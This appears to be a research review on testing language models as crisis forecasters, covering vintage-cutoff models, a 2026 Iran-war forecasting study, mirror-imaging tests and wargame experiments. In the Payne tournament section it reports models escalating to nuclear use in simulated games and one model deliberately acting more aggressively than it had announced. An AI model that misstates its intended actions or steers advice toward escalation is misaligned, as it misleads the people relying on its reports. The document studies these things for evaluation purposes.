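Turning a model into a chatbot can also introduce later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* argues that the cutoff has to hold in the system people use, not only in the underlying model. During Talkie's chat training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. TypewriterLM's builders were stricter, giving it example answers made only from words in an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A tester can avoid the problem by using the version without chat training, but that version only continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

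### Checking the cutoff by measuring surprise

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The text's surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of that probability, so each extra bit halves the probability. Dividing surprise by the text's length in bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable. If a model's training data contains nothing written after its cutoff, descriptions of later events should have higher surprise per byte than descriptions of earlier ones.

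Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 event descriptions from a *New York Times* feature rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On 2,344 events from Wikipedia, TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for those after it, a difference of about 37 bits for a 100-byte description. Surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries for Llama 3.1, a modern model of about the same size.

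Rising surprise is good evidence that most later text is missing, but it does not rule out leaks. Liu's model was supposed to be trained only on text up to 1840. Accounts of later events were about 1.38 times as surprising to it as accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. Yet a search of its training text found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840 and 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924, none of which Liu's tests on the model had revealed. The rise also began in the 1820s, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the training text end in 1820. The test therefore measures which sources a model was trained on and does not identify a single cutoff year.

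Unfamiliar words also raise surprise scores. Kocur's largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for vocabulary from after 1918 than for words of its own period. A description of a helicopter rescue might therefore get a high surprise score from Talkie mostly because of the word "helicopter", even if the rescue itself was not hard for the model to predict.

A more direct check is to ask the models about the events. The TypewriterLM evaluation tested several vintage models on 1,744 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some information that was not in the question.

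| Model | Correct, events before cutoff | Correct, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column does not rule out leakage, because a quiz can miss leaked events when a model recalls very little. TypewriterLM could recall only about one in sixteen of the earlier events, many of which it had probably read about. If leaked events are equally hard to recall, its single correct answer about a later event suggests that it had encountered 1% to 2% of the later events in training. Not requiring the year raises this estimate to about 3%. Both estimates are rough.

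A backtest's value depends on whether the model has read about the particular crisis, which is easier to check for vintage models than for commercial ones. TypewriterLM's builders released its training text, so a tester can search it for "Sarajevo" or "Archduke Franz Ferdinand" and read every passage that might refer to 1914. Outsiders cannot search the training text of the leading commercial models.

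### What a model of this size can do

Vintage models are weak even on questions that need no modern knowledge. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scored 77%. On a harder set, TypewriterLM scored 28%, barely better than guessing.

Some of the weakness is due to old and badly transcribed text. Talkie's builders trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web pages, and it did better than Talkie on average with the same amount of computation. Removing questions that assumed knowledge from after 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. The builders planned a larger model for summer 2026 and thought that old text would eventually support one as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would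 still be far weaker than the models governments can use now.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the closest thing to a crisis forecast from a vintage model. When asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned that a spark could set off a conflagration at any moment, and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria nine months after Talkie's cutoff, and Italy attacked Yugoslavia in 1941. But the answer cannot be scored because it gives no probability or deadline, and a forecaster who names enough flashpoints will usually get one right. Talkie's training data also included some text about the Second World War, so the question was not a clean test of forecasting.

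No published study appears to have scored a vintage model's forecasts of a crisis. Göttlich and colleagues mention that such models might forecast elections. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* complains that Talkie's announcement promotes the model's predictive abilities but is "devoid of evidence" that would let other researchers repeat the experiment.

### Which crises each cutoff allows

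A backtest with a vintage model works best on a crisis that came soon after the model's training cutoff, because the information packet has to cover everything that happened in between.

| Crisis | Cutoff and model | Question | Answer | What the packet has to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | 1913: TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B | Will Britain declare war on Germany by 31 August 1914? | Yes | The Sarajevo assassination, Austria's ultimatum to Serbia |
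| Manchuria, 1931 | 1930: Talkie | Will Japanese troops occupy the city of Mukden by 31 December 1931? | Yes | About nine months of news |
| Rhineland, 1936 | 1933: Ranke-4B | After German troops enter on 7 March, will French troops follow by 30 April 1936? | No | German rearmament, Hitler's earlier breaches of treaties |
| Korea, 1950 | 1946: Ranke-4B | Will China send troops into Korea on a large scale by 31 December 1950? | Yes | The Communist victory in China, two Korean states, the start of the Cold War |
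| Cuba, 1962 | 1946: Ranke-4B | Will Soviet missiles with a range of 1,000 km or more be in Cuba by 31 December 1962? | Yes | Sixteen years of history, including Castro's revolution and the arrival of long-range missiles |

July 1914 is the most promising case. Britain and Germany had both published their diplomatic papers on the crisis by the end of the 1920s, so the record covers both sides. It also includes competing human forecasts that a tester could score the model against. Prince Lichnowsky, Germany's ambassador in London, warned Berlin that Britain would fight, while Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg hoped until late July that it would stay out. TypewriterLM's cutoff is only half a year before the assassination, but its packet should probably include some background on the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, because most of the model's text comes from nineteenth-century books and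 nearly all of it is British or American.

Cuba is much harder to test. A 1946 model's training data contains nothing about the Warsaw Pact, the hydrogen bomb or Khrushchev's rule. The tester can't fill the gap with a short modern history, because a historian who knows about the missiles will choose background that points towards them. Yearbooks and intelligence estimates from the period would be safer, but they are long. The background, evidence, question and answer must all fit within TypewriterLM's limit of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that Talkie is also less able than leading modern models to stay coherent over long conversations.

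Most of the crises chosen earlier fall in a gap between model cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but they have only 110 million parameters and are built to analyse text, not write it. Kocur lists forecasting models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Neither paper lists a model with a cutoff between 1963 and 1999, so the Falklands, Able Archer and Kuwait have no suitable model. Copyright is one reason for the gap. Talkie, for example, stops at the end of 1930 because American works up to that date are free to use. The yearly models could forecast Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 or its seizure of Crimea in 2014, though Moscow's files on both remain closed.

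A tester can get a probability from a model that only continues text by comparing the surprisal it assigns to two opposing sentences. Suppose it assigns 40 bits to "Britain declared war on Germany" and 42 bits to "Britain remained neutral". The two-bit difference makes the first sentence four times as likely, which gives odds of 4 to 1 on war, or a probability of 0.8. But the result also depends on the wording, since "remained neutral" may be the more common phrase. The tester should average over many pairs of sentences and first try the method on crises from before the model's training cutoff.

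Because the models are weak, a poor score is hard to interpret, and comparing related models would be more informative. Researchers could ask the 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B to forecast Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, which only the 1946 version should have read about. If the 1946 version's forecasts were much better, the difference would show how much memory helps a model of that size. Talkie and its modern twin would allow a similar comparison, although they differ in the style and quality of their training text as well as in what they know.

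### A war that began after the cutoff

In a study that appeared on 18 March 2026, Li and colleagues tested five much stronger models on the 2026 Middle East war: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B. All had finished training before American and Israeli forces struck Iran on 28 February.

Li and colleagues picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the eve of the strikes, Iran's first retaliation, Qatar's halt to energy production, the succession of a new supreme leader in Iran and an Iranian apology to neighbouring states. For each moment they assembled a packet of news published since 1 February by 12 outlets. The packets grew from 158 articles at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. They put the newest articles first, kept up to 2,000 characters of each, and dropped the oldest when a packet passed 480,000 characters, or about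 120,000 tokens. They left in repeated and conflicting reports, as an analyst following the news would have seen them.

Each moment had three to five questions, for a total of 42, and the models answered each one once. The prompt asked for an analysis and then a probability. Two researchers read every answer and recorded the probability by hand. The models also answered five open questions at every moment, such as whether the conflict would become a global war, but the team did not score those answers.

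Li and colleagues scored each forecast as 1 − |p − y|, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This score equals the probability the model gave to what happened, so higher is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.5. The average over all models and questions was 0.72.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy and markets | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
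| Spread to other countries and new kinds of attack | 0.67 |
| Iranian leadership and political signals | 0.67 |

The questions on energy and markets may just have been easier. Few analysts would have struggled with the one asking whether attacks on a refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile, or the one asking whether gas importers would look for other suppliers after Qatar stopped production.

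Unlike the Brier score, this scoring rule rewards exaggeration. If a type of event happens 80% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 0.8 can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while one who always answers 1 can expect 0.80. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate a model's score. Because they published every model's score on every question, readers can calculate the Brier scores by squaring each score's distance from 1.

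| Model | Published score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

All five models did much better than 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 0.5. But beating 0.25 is easy when most questions have the same answer. If 80% of the events had happened, someone who answered 0.8 every time would have scored 0.16 without reading any news. The differences between the top four models are too small to be meaningful with 42 related questions about a single war.

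### Where the models misjudged the governments

On 28 February all five models correctly forecast that Iran would retaliate militarily, giving it a probability between 0.80 and 0.95. They also mostly forecast that Iran would aim at military bases instead of bombing indiscriminately, despite its officials' threats.

The models were much worse at judging what Iran would do about its treaties. On 2 March, after damage to the Natanz nuclear facility, Li and colleagues asked whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The average score was 0.18, the lowest of the 42 questions. Gemini scored 0.05, meaning it gave withdrawal a probability of 0.95. Its stated reasoning was that a government facing regime change would see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a liability. Claude's was that a formal exit was unlikely because it would invite immediate escalation, but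 its score of 0.34 implies a probability of 0.66, perhaps because it counted steps short of leaving the treaty. The question's wording left unclear whether such steps counted.

The models disagreed about which evidence mattered in forecasting whether Britain would become directly involved. Two missiles had flown towards British bases on Cyprus, and opposition politicians such as Nigel Farage were urging the government to join the American campaign. Gemini gave these demands a lot of weight and put the probability at 0.65. Claude put it at 0.18, pointing out that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf. Li and colleagues evidently recorded the answer as no. They group GPT-5.4 with Claude as a model that was not swayed by the politicians, but its score of 0.45 implies a probability of 0.55, closer to Gemini's.

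The forecasts about the United States were inconsistent. On 27 February GPT-5.4 gave American strikes on Iran a probability of 0.75. On a separate question, it gave a probability of 0.60 that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Gemini gave 0.75 and 0.65. Both events could happen, since a government can try diplomacy for a week and then attack, but a leader who asked only the second question would have been far less worried. GPT-5.4 and Gemini had both taken reports of progress at talks in Geneva as a sign that the military build-up was mainly for leverage. Claude gave strikes 0.90 and the diplomatic path 0.36.

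All five models also scored below 0.5 on whether the United States could deploy ground forces. Their answers emphasized that air power alone could hardly secure nuclear material or change a regime, so they probably forecast a deployment that had not happened when Li and colleagues stopped scoring. This reasoning is plausible about what the war aims required, but the American government may have preferred to fall short of those aims or to wait.

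### Problems with the test

Li and colleagues chose the moments in hindsight, by interviewing five people in the Middle East about the events they remembered most vividly and reviewing the news coverage. That method leaves out quiet days, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. A fixed schedule starting on 1 February would have included four weeks in which war was possible but had not started.

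Some questions contained news that the packets did not. Each packet stopped just before its event, so on 28 February the models learned of the American and Israeli strikes from the question about how Iran would respond. Several answered by describing what Iran would do if an attack came. Mentioning the strikes is fair in a question about retaliation, but it would give away the answer to a question about the strikes themselves.

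Later news also seems to have entered at least one packet. Claude's answer about Iranian retaliation on 28 February, reprinted by Li and colleagues, names Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, but their own timeline dates his succession to 3 March. Claude also reported Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries, although Iran's strikes were the next event on the timeline. It then gave retaliation a probability of 0.95, the highest of the five. The other four answers do not mention the succession. A news site may have updated an article and kept its original date, which would put new facts into an old entry. If so, the packet gave the models later facts that they could not have learned in training.

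The recorded outcomes also depend on when the team stopped checking for events. An event counted if it had occurred by the time of writing, with at least a week allowed for each question. Events in the questions from 27 February therefore had up to 19 days to occur, and those from 6 March had at most 12. The prompts contained no deadline, so a forecast was scored the same way whether it covered the next week or the next six months. Li and colleagues warn that events that had not yet happened might still happen, and they present the scores as a supplement to their reading of the models' arguments.

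Loose wording was another problem. "Could nuclear weapons be used as part of the conflict?" is literally a question about possibility, and the answer is nearly always yes. Another question asked whether bodies such as the European Union or the United Nations were likely to push for negotiations after Iran's apology. Four of the five models scored 0.25 or lower on it, but the result depends on whether a public appeal counts as pushing for negotiations.

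The study has no human baseline, so a score of 0.72 could be better or worse than a regional specialist would have scored. Specialists can no longer answer the questions fairly because they know what followed. Forecasts that people recorded on public forecasting sites in those weeks would still be usable if the sites asked similar questions with clear deadlines.

Li and colleagues archived the models' answers so that others could return to them. The estimates of when the fighting would ease are best suited to rescoring because they come with dates. On 6 March the models mostly expected a fragile pause in major hostilities in four to eight weeks, between 3 April and 1 May. Most of the yes-or-no answers would first need a deadline, and any deadline added now would be chosen with hindsight.

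### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

The safest way to keep the outcome from a model is to ask about something that has not happened yet. ForecastBench does this continually, asking models and people about future events and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Li and colleagues cite its 2024 finding that language models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is a poor guide to how they compare now.

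In a later comparison, from the study of simulated ignorance, models forecast about as well as Metaculus users did early on, using questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. But neither group scored much better than a constant forecast of 0.5. Matching early Metaculus users is also a much weaker result than matching experienced forecasters or a team of country specialists.

Forecasters in a crisis also have to update at the right speed. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. Their study of a war could have measured this, but its scored questions changed from one point in the war to the next. Asking each day for the probability that American troops would enter Iran by 30 April would have shown how quickly each model responded to the news.

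A government could run such a test now by having its analysts and a model answer the same questions on the same day, from the same documents, and storing both sets of answers until the deadline. It would need to keep asking questions, because nobody knows when a crisis will come. Questions about recent events also lose their value quickly. Once developers train new models on text from 2026, the 42 questions about the Middle East war will test those models' recall instead of their forecasting.

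## Testing for mirror-imaging

A model may misread an adversary even when it cannot know how the crisis ended. A Brier score can show that its forecasts were poor but not why. One possible cause is mirror-imaging, which means forecasting that the adversary will do what the forecaster would do. No published study appears to measure mirror-imaging in historical crises, so the procedure below is a proposal.

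### A proposed measure

For each decision point, the tester lists a few actions the rival could have taken. For Egypt in early October 1973, the list might be to keep negotiating, to raid Israeli positions along the Suez Canal, to cross the canal in force, or to put off any decision until the following year. Every option should be one a serious person could have considered at the time.

In one session, the model reads the information packet and picks the action it would take in the rival's position. In a separate session, it reads the same packet and gives a probability for each action the rival might take. The action with the highest probability counts as its forecast. The sessions are separate so that the model can't repeat its first answer. The wording of the first question also affects what the test measures. "You are Anwar Sadat. What do you do?" prompts the model to imitate Sadat, which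 is already a kind of forecast. "If you were responsible for Egypt's interests, which of these would you choose?" comes closer to measuring the model's own preference.

The tester then discards every case in which the rival did what the model would have done, because a forecast based on knowledge of the rival and one based only on the model's own preferences would both be correct.

Suppose the tester starts with 70 decision points, each with four possible actions, and 40 remain after this step. The counts below are invented.

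| The model's forecast | Cases | Expected if it picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its own choice | 22 | 10 |
| Same as what the rival did | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 8 | 20 |

The model's forecast matched its own choice in 22 cases (55%) and the rival's action in 10 (25%). If the forecasts favoured neither, these 32 cases would split about evenly, and 22 or more would match the model's own choice only about 2.5% of the time.

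Counting only the top forecast hides how strongly a model favors its own choice over the rival's actual action. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.34 counts the same as one that gives them 0.90 and 0.05. The tester should therefore also report the average probability the model gave to each.

Contamination makes mirror-imaging harder to detect. A model that has memorized accounts of the 1973 war will forecast that Egypt crosses the canal, whatever it would have forecast without them. When choosing its own action, it may also choose to cross because its training data includes Egypt's later recovery of Sinai, and the tester will then discard the case. The measure therefore needs the same protection from hindsight as any other backtest.

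### Why a match does not prove projection

A test that keeps only the cases in which the rival acted differently from how the model would have acted can make a good forecaster appear to be mirror-imaging. Suppose that in each of 100 crises the evidence supports a 0.7 probability that the rival will back down, and that the model would back down too. About 70 rivals back down, and the tester discards those cases. In the other 30 or so, the rival fights, and the tester counts the model's reasonable forecast that it would back down as mirror-imaging. Even a forecaster that used the evidence perfectly could therefore match its own choice in 22 of 40 cases.

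To interpret the count, the tester can give the same 40 packets to people who do not know the history and ask them for forecasts. If their forecasts match the model's own choice in 20 cases, the evidence pointed to those choices and the model's 22 is unremarkable. If theirs match in only 9, projection is a likely reason for the difference. This check is imperfect because language models learn from human writing, so the readers may share the model's preferences and project them too. Forecasts from a second model whose own choices differ from the first model's would be another useful comparison.

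Another test changes the rival's history but keeps its military position the same. One packet might describe a government that had backed down in its last three confrontations, and another a government that had fought in all three. A good forecaster should give different probabilities for the two packets, while one that relies on its own preferences would give nearly the same probabilities for both.

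### Changing what the forecaster wants

The most convincing test changes the forecaster's preferences but keeps the evidence the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind or Message?*, where two families of language models negotiated 160 times over job offers and supply contracts. Each side had a private points table showing how much it valued each of five issues, so the researchers knew exactly what each side wanted.

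They then froze the transcripts and had one model, acting as a bystander, say which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. The bystander also had a private table, with priorities that matched the negotiator's in one version and opposed them in the other. The transcript was identical in both. The bystander identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched and 51.6% when they were opposed. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

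This 15-point gap is hard to attribute to the evidence, which did not change. By comparison, rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it. The model's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors, averaging 0.537 when the model was right and 0.520 when it was wrong.

A model can therefore appear to understand a rival because the two want similar things. A cautious model would do well on a set of crises in which most rivals backed down, and the tester might mistake this for insight into foreign governments. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and opposed preferences, which would also be useful in a backtest.

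The experiment used only one model to answer questions about the transcripts, and bargaining over a salary is very different from a missile crisis. The result may also have a simpler explanation than projection, since any table of numbers in a prompt could bias the answer towards those numbers. Giving the bystander the same table, labelled as an unrelated person's priorities, would help to distinguish these explanations.

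Psychologists have a related test for the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as they do. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tried it on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, using four everyday dilemmas from a 1977 experiment. One dilemma was whether to pay or contest a speeding ticket that contained errors. The test on people compares the estimates of those who chose one option with the estimates of those who chose the other. The models' choices varied too little for this comparison. GPT-4 picked the same option all 40 times in three of the four dilemmas.

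The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked what share of the public would agree. In three of the four stories, each model's estimate depended on the choice it had been given, although the effect was generally weaker than in humans. These models are old now, but the method is still useful because a model will usually make the same choice in a given crisis each time. A tester who wants to see the effect of a different choice has to assign it.

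For Egypt in 1973, the tester could tell the model in one session that it had favoured crossing the canal and in another that it had favoured waiting. If the model then put the probability of a crossing at 0.45 in the first session and 0.20 in the second, the evidence could not explain the gap. But the model might have read the assigned choice as a hint about the answer. A third session that attributed the choice to an unnamed colleague would show how much of the gap came from the hint.

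### Assuming that the rival is rational

A forecaster can also go wrong by assuming that the rival is perfectly rational, regardless of how the forecaster itself would act. The analysts of September 1962 arguably did this when they doubted that Khrushchev would make a mistake.

Language models appear to have the same tendency. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, in 9,831 problems with records of real choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with what people chose, so they were informative but greatly overstated how closely people follow the rule.

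Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o better at predicting people's choices, but it also moved the predictions much closer to the rational rule. Without such reasoning, the predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the rational rule and 0.48 with people's choices. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions came closer to human choices. This suggests that a model can assume less rationality if the prompt gives it a reason to.

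Human reviewers may not notice the problem, because people also tend to treat others as rational. In a second experiment, the models inferred what people wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. A panel may therefore find a model's account of a foreign leader convincing because its members make the same mistake.

Guessing games give similar results. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which each player names a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. With numbers from 0 to 100 and a fraction of two-thirds, perfectly logical players who expected the same of each other would all answer 0. Real players reason through far fewer steps and guess higher. If they average 36, the target is 24, and a player who answers 0 loses to anyone who guessed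 closer to 24. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models including ChatGPT and Claude tend to lose in this way, whether their opponents are first-year students or experienced scientists.

Models do not necessarily treat everyone as a copy of themselves. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), whose title gives its main finding, tests whether a model changes its view of its opponents when told that they are "like you". A model that rates people as less rational than itself can still overestimate how rational they are.

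A tester can separate the two faults by asking the model, in a third session, which of the listed actions would best serve the rival's interests. When this answer differs from the model's own choice, the tester can see which of the two the forecast matches. Such cases may be few, since a model that reasons carefully will often choose for itself the action it thinks most rational.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

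*Mind or Message?* concerns contracts, and the experiments on rationality concern gambles and guessing games. *AI Arms and Influence* is closer to a crisis because it contains several hundred forecasts of a hostile opponent's next move. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in scenarios that ranged from a test of alliances to fear of a first strike.

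Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent. In the forecast phase, it named the action it expected from the opponent and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. In the decision phase, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides chose their actions at the same time.

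The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. The scale runs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers, with 0 for a return to the starting positions and 450 for a limited nuclear strike. The average error below is the average distance between forecast and action on this scale. A positive number in the next column means the opponent was more aggressive than the model forecast.

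| Model | Average error | Opponent's action minus forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Model's own average action, no deadline | Model's own average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 183 | 180 |

The error figures are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. All the conventional actions, from a diplomatic protest to general mobilisation, fall between 3 and 100. A model that forecast a formal protest (3) when the opponent sent troops on border raids (50) counted as accurate because it was within 50 points. One that forecast a nuclear campaign on the battlefield (725) when the opponent threatened its cities (850) was off by 125, although those two actions are next to each other on the list. A few misses at the nuclear end can therefore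 outweigh many at the conventional end, where most real crises stay. The models also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores.

The direction of the errors is consistent with mirror-imaging, but it could also reflect which opponents each model faced. GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in games without a deadline, underestimated its opponents, and Gemini, an erratic and often aggressive player, overestimated them. However, GPT-5.2 mostly faced two models more aggressive than itself, while Gemini spent nearly half its games against GPT-5.2, so a forecaster that always guessed near the average would have made errors in the same directions. Claude's forecasts also fit mirror-imaging poorly, because they had almost no bias even though Claude was as aggressive as Gemini on average.

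Payne calls one example "pure projection". Claude often deliberately acted more aggressively than it had announced, and GPT-5.2, whose own actions mostly matched its announcements, attributed this to "poor self-calibration". This is a good example of a model explaining a rival by its own standards, but it is a single passage from an assessment, not a forecast. In another turn of a game of the same type, GPT-5.2 correctly wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them".

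Payne's full results are online and could support a proper count of mirror-imaging. The record of each turn includes the forecast, the forecaster's own action and the opponent's action. A researcher could take the turns on which the two sides acted differently and check whether the forecast was closer to the forecaster's action or the opponent's. However, each model read its own forecast before choosing an action and had to explain how the two fitted together, so a match between them might mean that the forecast had shaped the action. To avoid this, the researcher would need to replay the turns and ask the model for its own choice in a separate session.

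### Failures near deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, but half of them ended well before then in an outright win. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its opponents did not adjust their forecasts enough to match this change.

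On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threats as a sign of weakening resolve. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On turn 19, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the battlefield (725). In a third, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but forecast only another threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950).

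These misses are not mirror-imaging, because Claude and Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's behavior up to that point, as an analyst trying to avoid mirror-imaging should. They gave too little weight to the approaching deadline, which had changed the consequences of restraint. A backtest that rewards a model for predicting from a rival's past behavior should therefore include cases in which the rival departed from that behavior, as Moscow did when it sent missiles to Cuba.

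The deadlines may not fully explain why GPT-5.2 became more aggressive. Payne wrote them into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models were told that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

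### How often the models went nuclear

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signal (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic attack (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

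At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, 450 on the scale, in 95% of the games. This slightly overstates how often the models used the weapons, because threats to attack cities rank higher, and on three occasions a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

GPT-5.2's 14% is also misleading because it represents two games in which GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. The rules included random accidents that could raise a nuclear action by one to three steps without the opponent knowing, and these turned GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 into 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

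No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. The tournament therefore did not test whether models could anticipate a concession, which leaders sometimes make, as Khrushchev did in October 1962.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down, but the reported rates differ. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of his study, Payne (2026) writes that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. The paper itself gives 25% as the rate for all 268 nuclear-level actions, including signals, and 18% as the rate at the tactical level. A table in its appendix shows 4 cases in 28, or 14%. Any of these figures is a reason to ask a model directly how a rival would respond to a threat, since an adviser that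 wrongly expects the rival to yield may recommend the threat.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In Payne's games, the opponents were other models, so their next moves could be observed. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which a model played a real country and people judged how well it did. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran the game in November 2025, with ChatGPT 4.0 playing Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. It began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, in the Arctic.

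The prompt told the model to weigh Russia's strategic goals, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before making one national decision each turn. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block it, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés found this mixture of pressure and ambiguity recognisably Russian.

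After the game, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's behaviour highly rational and methodical. It never made a nuclear threat, tried direct contact between leaders or did anything out of proportion. The specialists noted that real Russian decisions tend to be more volatile. Sherman Kent had similarly complained that the mock Kremlin's solutions were too perfect.

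Wolfe gives two likely reasons. The prompt rewarded caution by penalizing escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had also learned from a large body of written analysis, which may lead it towards reasoned, consensus-style answers. The second reason fits what Liu and colleagues found about gambles, but the exercise can't show how much each reason contributed, because the researchers didn't run the game again without the penalty. They also told the model to act for a state apparatus under Putin without describing how he takes risks, so the missing volatility may come from the instructions rather than the model.

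Wolfe suggests that future prompts should include sensitivity to humiliation, a taste for brinkmanship and a profile of the leader. These additions would probably raise the model's ratings. But if specialists supply a theory of Russian behaviour and then judge whether the model's moves look Russian, a high rating mainly shows that the model followed the theory. Using the same prompt to have the model forecast what Moscow did in past confrontations would test the theory.

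The raters could share the model's errors about Russia or make the opposite ones. Officers who expect Moscow to be volatile may mark down a cautious move that Moscow would have made. Wolfe acknowledges that the ratings stood in for real Russian players and that validating such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

### Students as the yardstick

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (March 2026), a larger comparison of models with people, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students who had played states and organisations in four simulations at American universities. The simulations covered the Middle East, the dispute over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Every round, a group picked one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six.

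| Model | Agreement with students, round 1 | Agreement with students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

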